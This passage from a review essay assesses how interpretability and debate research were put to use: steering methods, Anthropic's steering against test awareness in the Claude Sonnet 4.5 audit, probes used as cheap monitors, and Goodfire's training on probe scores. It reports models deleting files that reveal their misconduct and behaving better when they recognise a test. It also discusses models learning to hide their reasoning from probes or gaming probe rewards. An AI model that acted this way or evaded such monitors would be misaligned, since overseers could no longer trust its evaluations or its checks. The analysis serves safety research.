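Researchers on both sides have distinguished the two uses of debate. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were studying debate mainly for oversight rather than as a way for models to improve their own answers. Elasky and colleagues put "debate" in quotation marks when they describe the answer-improving method. Wynn and colleagues note that oversight came first and that some people call the newer method "multi-agent deliberation", which would be a clearer name.

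The shared name has still caused confusion. *RAudit* (2026) follows the 2018 proposal with a finding that debate often does worse than a single model, but that finding concerns how well models answer, not whether a weaker judge can supervise them. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) makes the opposite mistake and lists Khan and colleagues' oversight experiment as an example of multi-agent debate. Readers could therefore fault the oversight method for doing worse than a majority vote, though that comparison has little to do with oversight, because a vote among copies of a deceptive model would choose the deceptive answer.

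## Interpretability: what was adopted and for what purpose

People have used interpretability research to design better models, change how models behave, and check whether they are safe. The research is meant to reduce risk by helping people accurately understand how a model works. Some adopted methods still provide that understanding, but others use only an idea that interpretability inspired and work just as well if nobody understands the model.

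### Induction heads and faster language models

Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to compare each piece of text with everything before it. Interpretability researchers found that some parts of transformers, called induction heads, look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs".

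Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. State space models need less because they keep a running summary of fixed size, but in 2022 they were worse than attention models at predicting language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used the research on induction heads to find out why. It tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model saw a string of symbols containing a special marker, and when the marker came up again, it had to repeat the symbol that had followed it the first time. In the second, it saw pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and had to give the number that belonged to a letter.

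| Model | Induction head task | Recalling pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| H3 (the new design) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Older state space models had trouble remembering a particular symbol and comparing symbols in different places. Fu and colleagues designed H3 to do both. One component tracks the most recent symbols, another stores information for the rest of the text, and multiplying their outputs by other signals lets the model make comparisons.

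H3 also predicted ordinary web text better than older state space models. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.0, compared with 24.0 for the best of those models and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers reached 19.6. But a hybrid of two attention layers and the older Gated State Spaces reached 19.8, so the insight from induction heads explains very little of the H3 hybrid's advantage over the transformer, though it explains much of the pure model's improvement. A later survey, *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), credits H3 as the first model to close most of the gap between state space layers and attention.

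The artificial tasks were too easy. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models could find information in real documents. On one test, an H3 model with about 360 million parameters got 0.64% right and a transformer of the same size got 58%. The paper also proved that a model with a running summary can solve a harder version of the recall task only if its memory grows at least in proportion to the length of the text.

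Their own design, Based, uses exact attention over a short stretch of nearby text and, over the whole text, an approximation that takes less computation. With about 1.3 billion parameters, it beat Mamba by an average of 6.22 percentage points on three tests of recall and generated text about 24 times as fast as a transformer. But on the test where it did worst, it scored 24.4%, against the transformer's 73.2%.

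Potts lists H3 and Based among the clear cases of interpretability leading to improvements. They are also decent evidence that the account of induction heads was true, because it correctly predicted which missing ability was holding other models back. But the gains were in speed, memory and accuracy, not safety. Someone who builds a product on Based learns nothing about what the model is doing. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could even consider these designs a harmful result of interpretability research.

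### From an experiment to a training method

Representation fine-tuning grew out of an experiment for testing explanations. Suppose a researcher thinks that a few directions in a model's activations record whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" and on "The keys to the cabinet", then copies the values along those directions from the second run into the first. If the model now continues with "are" instead of "is", the claim has passed a good test. *ReFT* (2024) gives the edit as

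new activations = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

where b stands for the activations in the first run, s for those in the second, and R picks out the chosen directions. The edit removes the old values along these directions, puts in the new ones and leaves everything else alone.

LoReFT, the main version of representation fine-tuning, changes one term:

new activations = h + Rᵀ(Wh + c − Rh)

Here h is the model's current activations, and the edit uses nothing from a second input sentence. Training sets W, c and R so that the edited model gives the right answers on some task.

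The table compares LoReFT with LoRA, the standard way to fine-tune a model with little compute. The last row shows how often a judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Test | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions, 7 billion parameters | 74.7% | 80.2% |
| Commonsense questions, 13 billion | 80.5% | 83.3% |
| Arithmetic, 7 billion | 46.9% | 42.6% |
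| Arithmetic, 13 billion | 51.1% | 49.6% |
| Following instructions, 7 billion | 81.5% | 85.6% |

On the commonsense questions, LoReFT trained about 27 times fewer parameters than LoRA. Its weakness in arithmetic may come from the length of the written solutions, since LoReFT edits only a fixed number of positions in the prompt and the effect fades as the answer gets longer. Training fewer parameters saves memory and storage, but LoReFT adds a small, fixed amount of computation every time someone uses the model, whereas LoRA adds none once developers merge its changes into the model's weights.

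The original experiment tests a claim about what the model already does. LoReFT learns whatever edit improves the score, so a high score doesn't show that the edited directions meant anything before the edit was learned. *ReFT* accepts that the method may work by creating new causal pathways and leaves the question to later research. It also argues that if edits to a few directions spread across many neurons can make a model follow instructions in general, interpretability research is probably mistaken to study single neurons in isolation.

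Fine-tuning a model with LoReFT improves the model but doesn't explain how it works. The method itself had no safety property, since a developer can use it to train for almost anything. Later work has treated it mainly as an efficient way to adapt models. *HEFT* (2025), for example, mentions extensions for training across separate devices and for combining several skills.

### Steering towards the truth

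Steering for truthfulness started from the safety-relevant claim that a model can contain the right answer and still give a wrong one. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head in the open model LLaMA-7B. The best probe distinguished true answers from false ones 83.3% of the time. Across the benchmark, probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers.

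To close this gap, they picked the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate and added to each one's output

α × σ × θ

where θ is the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, σ is how much activations usually vary along it, and α is a strength that the researchers chose. If α is too high, the model declines to answer too often, so Li and colleagues used the benchmark's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness. The doubling of Alpaca's score is on this measure.

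Prompting was already competitive with steering in 2023. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% on its own, 43.5% with steering, 49.5% with example questions and answers in the prompt, and 51.4% with both.

In a separate control experiment, steering along random directions raised the score only from 30.5% to 31.2%, while steering along the truth direction raised it to 42.3%. The truth direction was therefore related to truthful answers on this benchmark. However, the benchmark mostly covers popular misconceptions, and Li and colleagues say they don't claim to understand what steering does inside the model. The result also doesn't show that the direction would expose a model that was lying deliberately.

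Developers can easily try the method. IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a tutorial for a steering toolkit, demonstrates it on the same LLaMA model as the original paper. The tutorial is a sign of interest among researchers, but it doesn't show that anyone uses the method in a product.

### DeepMind's trial on Gemini

Google DeepMind tried steering a commercial model toward truthfulness. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, and Mark Kurzeja hoped that more factual models would need less checking and give better feedback for training other models. They used BiDPO, which trains a steering vector so that adding it makes the right answer more likely and subtracting it makes the wrong answer more likely.

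They trained the vector on 256 questions from TruthfulQA and tested it on others from the same benchmark. The results changed when Google upgraded Gemini 1.5:

| Method | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 74.6% | 75% |
| Prompt with 256 examples | 78.8% | 95% |
| Steering with BiDPO | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

Steering worked slightly better on the new version than on the old one. But the new version had become much better at learning from examples in its prompt, so the gain from prompting rose from 4 points to 20. A team inside Google that had strongly preferred the steered model to a prompted one now strongly preferred the prompted one, and the project ended.

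The researchers also found problems with some of the early successes. Steering had seemed to raise one score for recognising made-up answers from 25% to 56%, but the labels in the data were reversed. The researchers also came to doubt whether TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions were good enough, and thought the vector might have learned simple patterns in how they were written. On the first version of the test, training on one question had raised the score by more than 10 points. One question can't teach a model many facts, so this gain fits the idea that the vector had learned the test's format.

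TurnTrout and Kurzeja called the result "largely negative" and credited Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had been sceptical of steering, with predicting it better. They still think steering has specific uses and offers clues about how models work.

Stopping was reasonable because the project aimed to make answers more factual, and a prompt did that better. But a prompt is part of the model's input, so the model may respond to it in ways the researcher didn't intend. Steering is more useful when a researcher wants to change how the model interprets a situation without adding anything to the prompt.

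### Steering against test awareness

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 invented scenarios that Anthropic used to audit the model before its release in 2025. Each tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting files that would reveal its own misconduct. The model did nothing wrong in any of them, but in more than 80% it said that the scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence that it would behave well elsewhere.

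The interpretability team collected 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to tests or fiction. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The team computed the other four by subtracting activations. For one, it took the activations for a prompt that described an AI being tested and subtracted those for a prompt that described an AI talking to a user. The team then steered the model away from each direction in turn.

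| Scenarios | Model mentions a test | Misbehaviour, normal | Misbehaviour, highest when steered | Older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 on research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The best-known result is a rise from 0% to about 8%. The 8% is the highest rate from 14 directions tried on one set of 100 scenarios, not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. Most of the other directions gave between 0% and 5%. With 100 scenarios, even a true rate of 3% would produce a zero about once in 20 tries.

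The team also checked whether any strong disturbance would make the model misbehave. Steering away from ten random features caused a smaller drop in talk of testing and no misbehaviour. This makes general damage an unlikely explanation, though Anthropic couldn't rule out subtler ones. In one example, the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it first, so steering may have made it think less carefully. Some directions may also have mixed the ideas of a test and good conduct.

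The result also doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 was plotting. Noticing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* stresses that the steered model was still at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models. But the model's perfect score clearly depended partly on recognising the test. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently and looked only at its behaviour, couldn't rule out that test awareness partly explained the low rates of deception.

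In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda attributes the success to subtracting the activations for a single pair of prompts, and contrasts this with years of ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The system card describes a larger role for autoencoders. The team found four of the ten features by looking for ones that became more active on these tests during training. In further, longer tests, "Fake or suspicious content" was one of the two directions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour. This fits DeepMind's view that autoencoders are good at finding things nobody thought to look for.

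Less than two months before the audit became public, Potts had written that he still had no safety success story to point to. The audit is a good candidate. It was valuable to Anthropic because it showed that a reassuring result deserved less trust, and it didn't make the model more capable. Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results from one test suite because the model recognised the tests too often. Steering still can't replace realistic tests, as Anthropic acknowledges.

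### Probes as monitors

Developers can also use interpretability to monitor deployed models. A probe for harmful requests uses activations that the model already computes, so it adds very little computation to each answer. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read each conversation.

To use invented numbers, suppose a service handles a million requests a day, a second model costs one cent per check, and a probe costs a hundredth of a cent. Checking every request with the second model costs $10,000 a day. Using the probe on every request and sending only the most suspicious 1% to the second model costs $200. A company unwilling to spend $10,000 a day might readily spend $200. The drawback is that the second model doesn't check the harmful requests that the probe misses.

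The probe's low cost is a performance argument that also protects the safety property. The saving comes from reading the model's activations, so a company would lose it if it stopped reading them. In terms of the earlier toy model, the probe lowers the cost of the full version, so a company doesn't need to care as much about safety to adopt it.

A probe that works on new kinds of requests shows that the model's activations contain information that predicts harm. It doesn't show whether or how the model uses that information. A monitor can work without such an explanation as long as the predictions stay accurate, but a probe can learn a shortcut, as DeepMind's researchers found when question marks distinguished the harmful examples in their data. Developers therefore need to test a probe again whenever the model or its users change.

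### Rewarding a model for pleasing a probe

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, put probes to a more controversial use in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026). They used the probes' scores as the reward in reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. In an essay on "intentional design", Goodfire compares ordinary training to steering a bus by looking in a fogged-up mirror, and argues that interpretability could let developers steer during training.

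Fact-checking is too slow and expensive for reinforcement learning, which needs a huge number of judgements. The team first had Gemini 2.5 check a sample of Gemma's claims with web searches, then trained probes to predict the verdicts from Gemma's activations. One probe finds factual claims in an answer and another picks out those that are probably false. Gemma then writes a correction or a retraction. Two more probes grade these, and the grade is the reward.

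Goodfire's own account, *Features as Rewards*, emphasizes the low cost. Grading each correction costs about 90 times less than it would with Gemini as the judge. Training took about 360 steps and cost about $2,500, which would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini. The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 new prompts and did no worse on standard benchmarks.

Only a small part of this came from a change in the model's first attempts. Goodfire divides the 58% roughly as follows:

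- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from putting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which kept it from building on earlier mistakes.
- 12.5 points came from corrections and retractions of individual claims.

The full system also generated 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose among them. The original model, monitored by the same probes but not trained on their scores, achieved a reduction of about 31%. So a developer could get more than half of the benefit without training on the probes' scores.

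That option matters because many safety researchers think such training is a serious mistake. The forum discussion *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* calls it an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique". The worry is that the model might learn to hide its thoughts from a probe. Developers would then lose the probe as a check and might not notice. Much the same worry is behind OpenAI's policy against grading written reasoning.

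Goodfire replies that its probes never run on the model being trained. That model writes text, a frozen copy of the original model processes it, and the probes run on the copy's activations. The model being trained can't earn a higher reward by rearranging its own activations, because the probes don't read them. *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with two of Goodfire's leaders, says the hope is that this makes it easier for the model to stop hallucinating than to evade detection.

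The early evidence supports Goodfire. After training, the probes worked as well on the new model's activations as on the original's. Using the probes to select from more versions of a correction also kept improving the results, which would be hard to explain if their scores had become meaningless.

But the frozen copy blocks only one way of cheating. A model could still learn to write false statements that the copy treats as true, much as models trained with RLHF learned to write wrong answers that people found convincing. And 360 steps may be too few for this problem to appear.

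Developers can use fact-checkers to test whether a hallucination probe still works after they train a model against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the model's claims are false before training and the probe flags 20%. After training, the probe flags 8%. If fact-checkers also find that 8% are false, the probe still works. If they find 18%, the model has mostly learned to make false claims that the probe misses. Nobody has an equally good independent check for whether a model is hiding its intentions, so a spoiled deception probe could go unnoticed for much longer.

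One participant in the forum discussion partly defends the general idea of connecting interpretability to rewards, arguing that human compassion works in a similar way. People feel bad when they merely believe a distant friend is suffering, so a signal from inside the brain apparently acts as a reward, and compassion doesn't wear off with age. The participant concludes that some ways of making that connection may be safe and others terrible, and that nobody yet has a theory to tell them apart. Another participant thinks it would be safe only if people understood every part of what the model was learning, because training would otherwise put pressure on the parts they didn't understand.

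Two smaller studies show that a probe can be accurate and still make a bad reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a probe that could tell almost perfectly whether a small model had solved an arithmetic puzzle. When they added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a similar failure in robotics that involved no training. Choosing actions that scored much higher on features from a sparse autoencoder didn't make the robot succeed more often.

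These failures involved different tasks and methods from Goodfire's, so they don't refute its result. But they mean that developers can't use a probe's accuracy before training to judge whether it is safe to train on. A cautious developer could train on some probes and keep others only for testing. The test probes might still degrade if they depend on the same information as the training probes, so the developer would also need to compare them with evidence from outside the model.
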